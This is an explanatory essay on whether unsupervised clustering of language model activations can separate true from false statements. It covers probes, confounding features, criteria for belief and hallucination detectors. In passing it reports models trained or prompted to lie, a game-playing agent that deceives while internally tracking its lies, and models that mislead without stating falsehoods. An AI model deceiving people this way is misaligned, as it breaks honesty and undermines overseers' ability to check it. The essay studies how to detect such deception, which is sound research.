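# Can unlabelled clustering of language model activations separate true from false statements, and what would that show?

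## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. As it reads, it computes a long list of numbers for every word at every stage of processing. Researchers have asked whether these numbers differ systematically between true and false statements, and whether an algorithm can find the difference without being told which statements are true. Clustering means sorting items into groups without labels, which are the answers that some other methods are given.

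One of the templates that Marks and Tegmark (2023) used to write simple statements in *The Geometry of Truth* says that a named city is in a named country. Suppose a researcher fills it in four hundred times, using the wrong country in half of them, to produce statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The model reads the statements one at a time, and the researcher stores the numbers it computes at each full stop. A second program then divides those four hundred lists of numbers into two groups, without access to the statements or to which ones are true. Do the two groups separate the true statements from the false ones? If so, what does that show about the model?

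Truth here means factual accuracy. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial, unambiguous statements, so that a failure to separate the true ones from the false ones would not simply mean that the model lacked the relevant information.

### From a sentence to a point in space

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) traces the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" through a model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. "Mike" might become 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and so on. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer is a round of computation that updates the list at every token, using that token's current list and those of the tokens before it. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last token into probabilities for the next word, and "Angels" might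 rank near the top.

An activation, also called an embedding, a hidden state or a representation, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one word position. Information moves only forwards through the text, so in "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers therefore usually use the activation at the last word or at the punctuation mark after it. They tend to avoid the earliest layers because they reason that a model has to process grammar and word meaning before it can assess a claim.

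Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use a toy picture with only two, so each statement is a dot on a sheet of paper. A direction is then a line across the sheet. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives its position along that line as a single score, calculated by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a statement at (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and a statement at (1, −2) scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. A truth direction, if a model has one, would be a line along which true statements score high and false statements score low.

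A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, rather than the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using only a brain scan to infer whether a person believes a claim they are considering. A labelled probe is trained on statements already marked true or false. It gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe until the numbers are close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. An unlabelled probe is trained without these marks, so its direction has to come from some pattern in the activations themselves.

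Two standard methods for finding such patterns are principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means. PCA subtracts the average activation from every activation, then finds the direction along which the results vary most. This direction, called the top component, would run down the length of a cigar-shaped cloud of points. Each activation's position along it is a score, and splitting the scores at zero gives two groups. K-means starts with k provisional centres, where k is 2 for true and false. It assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

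Neither procedure refers to truth. PCA picks out the most salient features, where a feature's salience is the share of the variation in a set of activations that it accounts for. Suppose half of the four hundred statements are about cities and the other half are about the meanings of Spanish words. If subject matter affects the activations more than truth does, the top component will separate the statements by subject, and this will be a correct result for PCA. Subject matter is then a competing feature, which is any property other than truth that could produce the clusters. Another candidate is polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or contains a negation such as "not".

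Even if the algorithm separates true from false statements perfectly, it returns only group A and group B. A person or another procedure still has to decide which group to call "true". This decision is the sign choice.

Researchers often grade a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 5, 4 and 2, and three false ones score 3, 1 and 0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Choosing the opposite sign for the scores would turn 0.89 into 0.11. Calculating AUROC requires truth labels, even when the clustering used none.

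### Why anyone wants to do without labels

People can easily label a statement like "Chicago is in Canada" as false. Avoiding labels matters for harder questions, where the people who would write the labels are wrong or cannot tell what is true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) begin *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with two ways ordinary training can lead a model to produce false statements. A model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained to write what human raters score highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues expect that making models larger will not fix these problems by itself, because they come from the training objective and not from the model's capabilities.

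Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a small example of a task that people cannot label reliably. They asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time on the test examples, while a model with access to correct labels reached 80 per cent. Wen and colleagues expect the same difficulty wherever models outperform people.

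A probe trained on labelled easy facts may not carry over to hard ones, because the easy facts are an unusual sample. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that training a probe requires knowing the ground truth, which is available for the board game Othello but much harder to get in realistic cases. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". People want to know how a model rates this sentence, but nobody can put it in a test set because its truth isn't settled. The statements that do get labels are settled, and for those, what is true is nearly the same as what most educated people accept.

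A model's answers may not reveal what it represents internally, so asking it may not be an adequate substitute for examining its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model asked for its beliefs probably produces a reasonable answer in keeping with its training, without inspecting its own activations. In a more worrying case described by Burns and colleagues, an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from lying to one another, might learn to deceive well and still represent internally that it is lying.

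Hence the hope that Burns and colleagues put forward in 2022: to find inside a model "what language models know, distinct from what they say", using neither labels nor the model's answers. Collin Burns set out the reasoning at greater length in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). A program trained only to predict text has a reason to track truth, because a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, much as a gloomy passage will probably stay gloomy. Neural networks often store useful features in a simple form, sometimes as a direction. And truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a claim and its negation cannot both be true. (The method that Burns and colleagues built on this last point, contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains an unlabelled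 probe on contrast pairs, which are the same question completed with two opposite answers.)

The post also explains why a label-free method might keep working on questions too hard for humans to check. The method never relied on human answers, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail when humans can't provide them. Success on checkable questions would therefore be some evidence that the method also works on uncheckable ones.

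This argument is weaker than it may look, because the model's features might change even if the method does not. Burns guessed that the language models of 2022 represented something close to "what a human would say is true", and that only later, more capable models would also represent what they themselves take to be true. The two would largely coincide on checkable questions. Burns and colleagues also require that the model be able to judge whether an input is true and actually do so while processing it, but they did not claim to know when this condition holds.

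### Truth, information, belief and assertion

Much of the disagreement over these methods comes from confusing four things: a statement being true, a model containing information about whether it is true, the model treating it as true, and the model outputting it.

Whether a statement is true depends on what it says and what the world is like. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false whether or not a model reads it.

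One thing carries information about another when the two are correlated. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional philosophical examples: smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers about temperature. In this sense, activations carry information about truth if someone could use them alone to tell true statements from false ones better than by guessing. Probes test for this. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual inference that a successful probe shows the model has learned information relevant to the property. But the model may not use that information, just as a thermometer on the wall can show a room's temperature without controlling the boiler.

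Treating a statement as true requires more, because the model has to use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out two criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: a pattern of activations bears information about some property, and the system uses that information to perform its task. Chalmers makes the same distinction between activity that correlates with the state of the world and activity that affects later processing in the system. If a model treats "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true, this should affect its later computations, such as working out which currency a visitor to Chicago will need.

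However, a model can use a piece of information without believing it. A model continuing a story in which Chicago is in Canada would also give the visitor Canadian dollars. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from imagining by the standard that applies to each, since a false belief is defective but a false imagining may not be. Belief also differs from knowledge. On the usual view, which *Belief in the Machine* (2024) describes, knowing something entails that it is true and that one believes it, but believing it does not entail that it is true. So when a model is mistaken about a fact, sorting statements by truth gives different groups from sorting them by what the model believes.

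Whether a language model can believe anything is controversial, partly because people usually take beliefs to require a mind. Chalmers suggests a less demanding notion, a generalised attitude that even a thermostat could have towards the temperature, and this is enough for the clustering question. Chalmers also separates standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from judgements that are active at a given moment, which would appear in its activations. Clustering activations can detect only these judgements, so the method depends on the model judging a statement while reading it.

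To say something is only to output the words, and people say many things they do not assert, such as when they read aloud, tease or misspeak (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026). A false output is therefore not necessarily a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. They apply this definition to a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to give the reply by reflex, without judging whether it is true.

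Papers use these terms differently, which makes it easy to read too much into a result. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. This resembles AUROC, except that it compares answers within a question. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal computations. They call it hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than any score based on output. The definition is clear and captures a real gap between what is inside a model and what it outputs. But by the distinctions above, it measures information, since the internal score comes from a labelled probe and the definition does not require the model to use what the probe reads.

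### Two claims

One practical claim about clustering is that the groups can be used to detect whether a statement is true. This claim holds if the groups match truth often enough to be useful on the statements someone intends to check, and why the method works is secondary.

The other claim is that the groups show that the model represents truth. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the model would then have to internally tag a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and use the tag, along with other information, to determine what it writes. This claim depends heavily on why the clusters match the split between true and false statements, because a feature other than truth could produce the same match.

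Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction for lie detectors. What they call the weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something merely correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident statements about belief, such as a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A safety argument that relies on such a statement works only if the strong hope is true.

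Either claim can be true without the other. If the true statements in a collection happen to use more familiar phrases, clusters based on familiarity will separate them well from the false ones, even if the model doesn't represent truth. Conversely, a model might represent truth along a direction that accounts for little of the variation in its activations. A probe trained on labelled statements could find that direction even if PCA missed it, so a failed clustering is poor evidence that the representation is missing.

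A model may also have more than one representation of truth. Researchers still dispute whether models encode truth in a general way, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge at the start of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. If a model has different directions in its activations for different kinds of truth, clusters that correctly separate true from false statements about cities may not help with arithmetic or ethics.

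## What would show that a cluster is about truth

Suppose clustering the four hundred city statements puts 196 of the 200 true statements and only 4 of the 200 false ones in group A. Calling group A "true" then gives an accuracy of 98 per cent. The activations therefore carry information about truth on these statements, but any other feature that correlates with truth in this collection could produce the same two groups. One such feature is how familiar the pairing of city and country is, since "Tokyo" and "Japan" often appear together in print and "Chicago" and "Canada" less often.

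A cluster may reflect a property that only coincides with truth in the statements tested. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this with an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the grass and the sand, and then label a cow on sand as a camel. They list properties that could be mistaken for truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Choosing the statements more carefully removes some of these coincidences but can't remove them all, because researchers can only label statements that someone has been able to check.

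To tell whether a cluster reflects truth or another feature, such as familiarity, a researcher needs statements for which the two explanations predict different results. One option is to make familiar pairings equally common among the true and the false statements, so that a score based on familiarity would have an AUROC of about 0.5. A more demanding option is to put the familiar pairings in the false statements. The AUROC of a familiarity score would then fall towards 0, while that of a truth score would stay near 1.

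Reversal only works if the researcher decides beforehand which group counts as true. Otherwise, someone could swap the groups' names and report a failure as a success. The direction should also stay fixed, because a clustering refitted to each dataset might group statements by familiarity in one and by truth in the next. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one fixed direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of probes fitted separately to each condition.

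The table applies this reasoning to the main competing features.

| Competing feature | What the groups would look like | Test that would tell it from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Statements on one subject fall together, true or false | Use one topic, or equal numbers of true and false statements in each |
| Length | Long statements fall in one group, short ones in the other | Match true and false statements for length, then make the false ones longer, then shorter |
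| Last word | Statements with the same ending fall together | Use each ending equally often in true and false statements |
| Size of the activation | One group has larger numbers overall | Rescale all activations to the same size and cluster again |
| Text likelihood | Probable wording falls together, including familiar falsehoods | Add a context that makes the false ending more probable than the true one |
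| Answer word | All the "yes" completions fall together | Make "yes" the right answer half the time, and vary the words or symbols used for the answers |
| Polarity | Affirmative statements fall in one group, negated ones in the other | Include true and false statements of both kinds |
| Agreement with a speaker | Whatever a speaker in the text believes falls together | Give the speaker false beliefs |
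| Common human opinion | Popular misconceptions fall among the truths | Use misconceptions, and truths that few people accept |

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made a wrong answer to a question more probable than the right one by first showing models a series of questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. To separate truth from a speaker's belief, they told the model to play a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. They also tested compliance with instructions. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

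A statement has no truth value until it is nearly complete. But in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found that existing probes confidently assigned true or false labels at earlier words, such as "the", "city" and "of". A probe that does this is responding at least partly to something other than truth.

One way to separate truth from human opinion is to use falsehoods that people once believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed with falsehoods that they did not. The direction separating the two kinds was almost at right angles to that of a truth probe trained with labels. This is some evidence that the probe was not simply measuring what people of that era would have accepted, though the paper acknowledges that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead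 of belief.

### Robust groups that match no real category

A grouping can pass several controls and still not match the category a researcher names it after. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, demonstrated this with grammatical constructions, which are patterns that join a form to a meaning, such as the passive. They collected 100 sentences for each of five constructions and averaged each sentence's activations over the last two layers of Pythia 1.4B, a small language model. They then used k-means to divide each set of 100 into two groups. Linguists would say that each set contained only one construction, so there was no grammatical difference for the algorithm to find.

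Next they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, as a linguist might to test whether the groups were separate constructions. They measured its success with the f-score, which counts both missed items and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. The f-score ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for the same kind of classifier on the five real constructions. They ran the test on the original activations and again after subtracting the activations of the same sentence with its words shuffled, to correct for vocabulary and topic. In nine of the ten cases the test wrongly confirmed a category, and in the tenth k-means found only one group. Sentence length alone did not explain the groups either.

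K-means with two centres always divides the points along a flat boundary halfway between the centres. The classifier that Dunn and Eida used also draws a flat boundary, so it was almost certain to relearn the division and score highly. The high scores are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the model had learned constructions unknown to humans, but they clearly show that recovering a cluster doesn't test whether it was named correctly. Work on truth has an advantage because the truth labels used for grading come from outside the activations. A match with those labels is informative, although clusters that reflect how familiar the statements are could also produce one.

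### Standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means matching the truth on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. The city clusters meet this requirement, with 98 per cent accuracy. Their eight misplaced statements are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge that people used to label them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label it false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no belief about it. They also tested statements about invented places, such as "The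 city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found that models encode a third signal for these, separate from those for true and false. K-means with two groups would have to place each of these statements with either the true ones or the false ones.

Coherence means that the grouping respects the logical relations between statements. "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" should fall in the opposite group from "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a rewording of either should stay in the same group as the original. Combinations should be grouped correctly too, so "Tokyo is in Japan and Chicago is in Canada" belongs in group B. Groups that follow familiarity will probably fail on negated statements, because adding "not" leaves the two names unchanged.

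Researchers can test coherence without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it can't be both even and odd. However, coherence is too weak to pick out truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann show with basic probability. Take any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1,

because the second possibility is the negation of the first. If a statement has a probability of 0.7 of being both true and commonly believed, the alternative has a probability of 0.3. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore give the two members of a contrast pair scores that add up to 1, just as a probe for truth would.

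Uniformity requires the same direction, read in the same way, to work across subjects. The direction found from the city statements should also separate "Seven is larger than two" from "Two is larger than seven". If true statements score high for cities and low for numbers, uniformity fails, even though choosing the sign separately for each subject would give perfect accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly on practical grounds, because a model that tracked truth differently in different subjects might still have beliefs in some sense, but a single direction could not reveal them.

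The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state when working out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine moving the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using the state as a belief. If the model uses the city clusters in the same way, moving the activation for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" from group B to group A should change its answer about which currency a visitor needs. The test is harder to interpret when a model's aims are unknown, since an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief to produce different answers.

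A probe's accurate answers may not be the model's beliefs if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone can forecast prices well by reversing his tips. Those forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs, and he invests according to his own predictions.

### Harding's criteria and the possibility of error

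Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The first two, information and use, correspond to accuracy and use above. The third is that the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

Her test of whether a model uses information about a property is to reduce that information without changing the information about other properties. The output should then get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should bring both close to 50 per cent. If the model instead switches to "was", the change has affected something else. In the city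 case, removing information about truth should make the model unsure about the currency without affecting its grammar.

A model misrepresenting a statement is different from a probe misclassifying it. If "The city of Chicago is in Canada" falls in group A, the clustering may have misplaced it. The model misrepresents the statement only if its later layers treat it as true. Harding would check this by moving the activation to where it should be and seeing whether the model's answers improve. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation unnecessary, since anything that represents truth could assign the wrong value.

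Researchers can study cases where a model's view is wrong by implanting false claims in it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models given false information through prompts or further training. Standard truth probes often classified the implanted claims as true and the corresponding real facts as false. A direction that follows the model's own view should produce this result, but so might one that follows likelihood, because the implanting may also have raised the probability the model assigns to the false claims.

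*Representation in large language models* objects that misrepresentation need not explain failure, because the same representation can produce success or failure depending on the algorithm that uses it. It also objects that Harding's account is less general because it ties each representation to a particular task. It is also unclear what standard makes the model wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a model which predicts the next word well has made no mistake by the standard of next-word prediction, even if the word completes a falsehood. Harding avoids this problem by stipulating the task. That is reasonable for an experiment on factual questions, but it means the experimenter supplies the standard of truth.

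### Whether models have reason to track truth

Levinstein and Herrmann respond to two arguments that looking for a truth representation is misguided from the start. Emily Bender and colleagues described language models in 2021 as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model only computes which words are likely to follow others, so its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. On his view, a model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

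Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments rest on a confusion between a system's goal and its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, tracking truth could help a model predict text, as Burns also argued. But Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that a model must track truth. Philosophers have modelled situations in which an organism does better by not learning about its surroundings at all, and prediction might put little pressure on a model to form beliefs. Whether it does is largely an empirical question.

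*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that the pressure exists. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked as false 2.09 per cent of the event mentions that had a definite label. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice that. A model can therefore improve its predictions slightly by assigning a higher probability to further false statements once an article has contained one. The evidence is indirect because the labels record whether reported events happened, not the errors that people most want to detect.

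A model can also improve its predictions by learning which words occur together, which is easier than tracking truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Strong associations often produce the right word, but they can also produce falsehoods.

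Critics also argue that a model trained on text may have no model of the world, in which case its internal states could not be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that they have not fully answered this objection. In a later paper, Goldstein and Levinstein try to rebut one form of it, the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of how a system that receives only text could understand anything about the external world.

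### When a detector works without representing truth

For the practical claim, a feature that reliably accompanies falsehood is enough, as long as it continues to do so.

Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B's activations clearly distinguished correct answers from only one of two kinds of error. They had the model complete 12,293 factual prompts and sorted its errors by how much it had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and recording how much the output probabilities changed. Existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when telling correct answers from errors where the model had relied little on this knowledge, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the errors came from strong associations with the subject. The activations mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something. Consistent with this,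 middle-layer activations at the subject's name were about 5 per cent smaller for low-reliance errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for errors from strong associations.

The detectors looked good overall because 84 per cent of the errors were of the kind they could catch. That proportion depends on how popular the subjects are. Almost all the errors about the least popular subjects were detectable, but nearly three in ten errors about the most popular came from strong associations, which the detectors could not catch. A detector could therefore become less reliable if users asked more about better-known people, even if neither the model nor the detector changed.

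Training a probe with labels does not prevent this. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a labelled probe developed by Cooney and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUROC was 0.90 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a prompt to play a character such as a conspiracy theorist, but 0.33 when both followed the character prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the same probe passed the tests for likelihood, speaker's belief and compliance almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both kinds of answer followed the character prompt. It failed because of some feature that those three tests did not cover. Cooney and colleagues had found that activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

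Even a detector that responded to truth would miss some deceptions. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false.

It is reasonable to use a detector that relies on a feature correlated with truth while someone can keep checking it against known answers from the same source as the statements it will judge. This stops being safe when the source changes unnoticed or when nobody knows the answers. Unlabelled methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. On those questions, the only reason to trust a detector is evidence about what it responds to, so the claim that it can tell true statements from false ones depends on the claim that it responds to the model's representation of truth.

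## Clustering statements one at a time

The most direct unlabelled method runs PCA or k-means on the activations of individual statements. A small example with invented numbers shows how much the salience of truth matters.

### A worked example with two topics

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 3 for statements about cities and −3 for statements about Spanish words. The second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If all four combinations of topic and truth are equally common, a quarter of the statements lie at each of the points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

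The average activation is (0, 0), so the variance along each axis is the average of the squared values, which is 9 for topic and 1 for truth. The top component is the topic axis, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. Splitting the scores at zero puts the city statements in one group and the Spanish ones in the other. Half of each group is true, so calling either group "true" gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, even though a probe using only the second number would classify every statement correctly.

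K-means makes the same split because it searches for groups whose members have small squared distances from the group's centre. Grouping by topic puts the centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so every statement has a squared distance of 1. Grouping by truth moves the centres to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which raises the squared distance to 9. From some starting centres, k-means can stop at the truth grouping, but anyone who tried several starts and kept the tightest groups would discard that result.

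Subtracting each topic's average fixes this. The average city statement is (3, 0), so subtracting it leaves the city statements at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the Spanish statements end up at the same two points. Truth is now the only thing that varies, and both methods find it. This requires someone to know each statement's topic, but not whether it is true.

Subtracting each topic's average works less well when the topics differ in how often their statements are true. If nine in ten city statements are true, their average is (3, 0.8), and subtracting it leaves the true ones at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8 on the truth axis. If only one in ten Spanish statements is true, the true ones are at 1.8 and the false ones at −0.2 after subtraction. The variance due to truth falls from 1 to 0.36, and a true city statement is only 0.4 away from a false Spanish one, so a little noise would mix them up.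 Subtracting averages also doesn't help when truth lies along different directions for different kinds of statement, as it can for affirmative and negated ones.

### Pictures of templated statements

Marks and Tegmark published plots in 2023, and revised them in 2024, in which truth was among the most salient features. They wrote each of their main datasets from a single template, such as "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y", where x and y are numbers written as words. They ran the statements through three sizes of the LLaMA-2 language model (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) without any instruction to judge them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they took the activations from layer 15, at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They then found each dataset's top two components and plotted every statement as a dot, coloured by whether it was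 true.

In the two larger models, the true and false statements separated clearly. They did not separate in the early layers but did so quickly in the early-middle ones, and more complicated statements separated later. Marks and Tegmark's interactive plots of the earlier LLaMA-13B, on a companion website, show that pairs of city statements joined by "and" separated four layers later than single city statements.

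Other features also produced clusters. In the smallest model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface characteristics, such as whether they contained "eighty". When Marks and Tegmark took the activation at the last word instead of the punctuation mark, statements ending in "China" sometimes formed a cluster whether or not they were true. On the website, "and" statements that named the same country in both halves formed a separate cluster.

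The colours make the plots look more like successful clustering than they are. A plot of two components shows that true and false statements separate in that plane, but a reader needs the colours to see where the dividing line should go. In the LLaMA-13B plot for "x is larger than y", one axis separated true from false statements and another tracked the difference between the two numbers. An algorithm without labels could not identify which axis was truth. The statements about companies, which used three templates, did not separate by truth because the top two components mostly reflected the template. To see truth in the more varied datasets, Marks and Tegmark used the axes that PCA had found for the city statements.

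### Why careful selection is a form of supervision

In the worked example, PCA failed because topic had a variance of 9. Using one template and one topic per dataset reduces that variance to nearly zero before PCA begins. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets this way because they wanted statements that varied little in anything except truth.

They made several smaller choices for the same purpose. They used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, because with smaller numbers the top components mainly reflected the numbers' size. For the false city statements, they chose wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that statements ending in "China" would not be mostly true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous translations by hand.

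These choices are a form of supervision, because they remove other patterns the algorithm might find. Some can be made without knowing any answers. Someone with a list of unresolved questions could write them all to one template, or subtract the average activation for each topic. But a researcher who doesn't know which statements are true can't ensure that half of them are, or match the wrong countries to the right ones. The pictures are still good evidence that the activations carry information about truth, because labels are allowed when testing for that. They are weaker evidence that PCA would separate true statements from false ones when nobody could label them.

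### Open-domain claims and the size of activations

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They asked the model to assess statements as "True" or "False" and recorded its activations just before it answered. True and false city statements began to split at layer 8, were almost separable with a straight line by layer 14, and stayed apart until layer 32, the last. The same analysis showed no separation at any layer on two open-domain collections, CommonClaim (miscellaneous claims written by another model) and CounterFact (assorted facts, such as what language a person spoke).

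Long and colleagues give the same explanation as in the worked example, that in longer, more varied sentences the top components reflect vocabulary and grammar. The model's own errors account for only part of the failure. Under a neutral instruction, it classified about 76 per cent of the CommonClaim statements and 75 per cent of the CounterFact statements correctly, compared with 97 per cent of the affirmative templated ones. A grouping that followed its classifications would therefore have matched truth roughly three-quarters of the time.

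The clear separation for cities is harder to interpret because the model was about to output "True" or "False" and was nearly always correct, so the two groups could reflect its next word. The loss of separation on open-domain claims is therefore more informative, since even asking the model to judge each statement did not make truth salient enough for PCA to find.

Sometimes the top component reflects the size of the activations rather than the content of the statements. An activation can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its size. When many arrows point in roughly the same direction but differ in length, most of the variation lies along that direction, so PCA returns length as the top component. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) found an extreme case in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 12, the top component accounted for 92.2 per cent of the variation, and its correlation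 with activation size was 0.99995. After Lee rescaled every activation to the same size, the top component accounted for 26.1 per cent.

Lee's 85 prompts contained coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and unresolved statements rather than true and false ones, so the study doesn't measure how well truth clusters. But it shows how PCA can miss information that is present in the activations. A probe trained on coherence labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This competing feature is easy to remove because rescaling needs no labels, but the next most salient feature may not be the one the researcher wants.

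### Detectors trained on a model's own answers

In practice, people mostly want to check model outputs. Several methods for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported outputs presented as fact) analyse activations from large numbers of unlabelled answers.

Plain k-means has not separated true statements from false ones well. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) used PCA to reduce activations to 100 dimensions and then clustered them. The clusters had no obvious relationship to hallucination, although two had slightly higher hallucination rates. Because the analysis pooled activations from different layers, layer became a competing feature, and the points formed a horn shape that followed the order of the layers.

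Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, proposed a more elaborate method. It has five steps:

1. Collect a model's answers to many questions, without marking which are true.
2. Give the model each question together with its answer, and store the activation at the last token from one layer.
3. Use PCA to find the top k directions.
4. Score each answer by how far it lies from the centre along those directions.
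5. Put the answers that score above a threshold in a "hallucinated" group and the rest in a "truthful" group, then train a small neural network to tell the groups apart. The network scores new answers.

If an answer's positions along the k directions are p₁ to pₖ, its score in step 4 is

(σ₁p₁² + σ₂p₂² + … + σₖpₖ²) / k,

where each weight σ is larger for directions with more variation.

Squaring removes the sign, which shows which side of the centre a statement is on. In the worked example, every statement is 3 units from the centre along the topic axis and 1 unit along the truth axis, so all four kinds of statement get the same score and the method cannot separate them.

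HaloScope instead chooses the sign by assuming that most of the model's answers are true. Suppose that only truth varies, with true answers at 1 and false ones at −1, and that one answer in ten is false. The average is then 0.8, so true answers are 0.2 from the centre and false ones are 1.8 from it. Their scores, which are the squared distances, are 0.04 and 3.24. If a fraction π of the answers is false, the scores are 4π² for true answers and 4(1 − π)² for false ones. These are equal when half the answers are false, and true answers score higher when more than half are false.

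Du and colleagues tested their detector on answers from LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They reported AUROCs of 0.79 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.77 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. A version trained on fully labelled answers scored 0.81 on TruthfulQA, so the labels seemed to add little.

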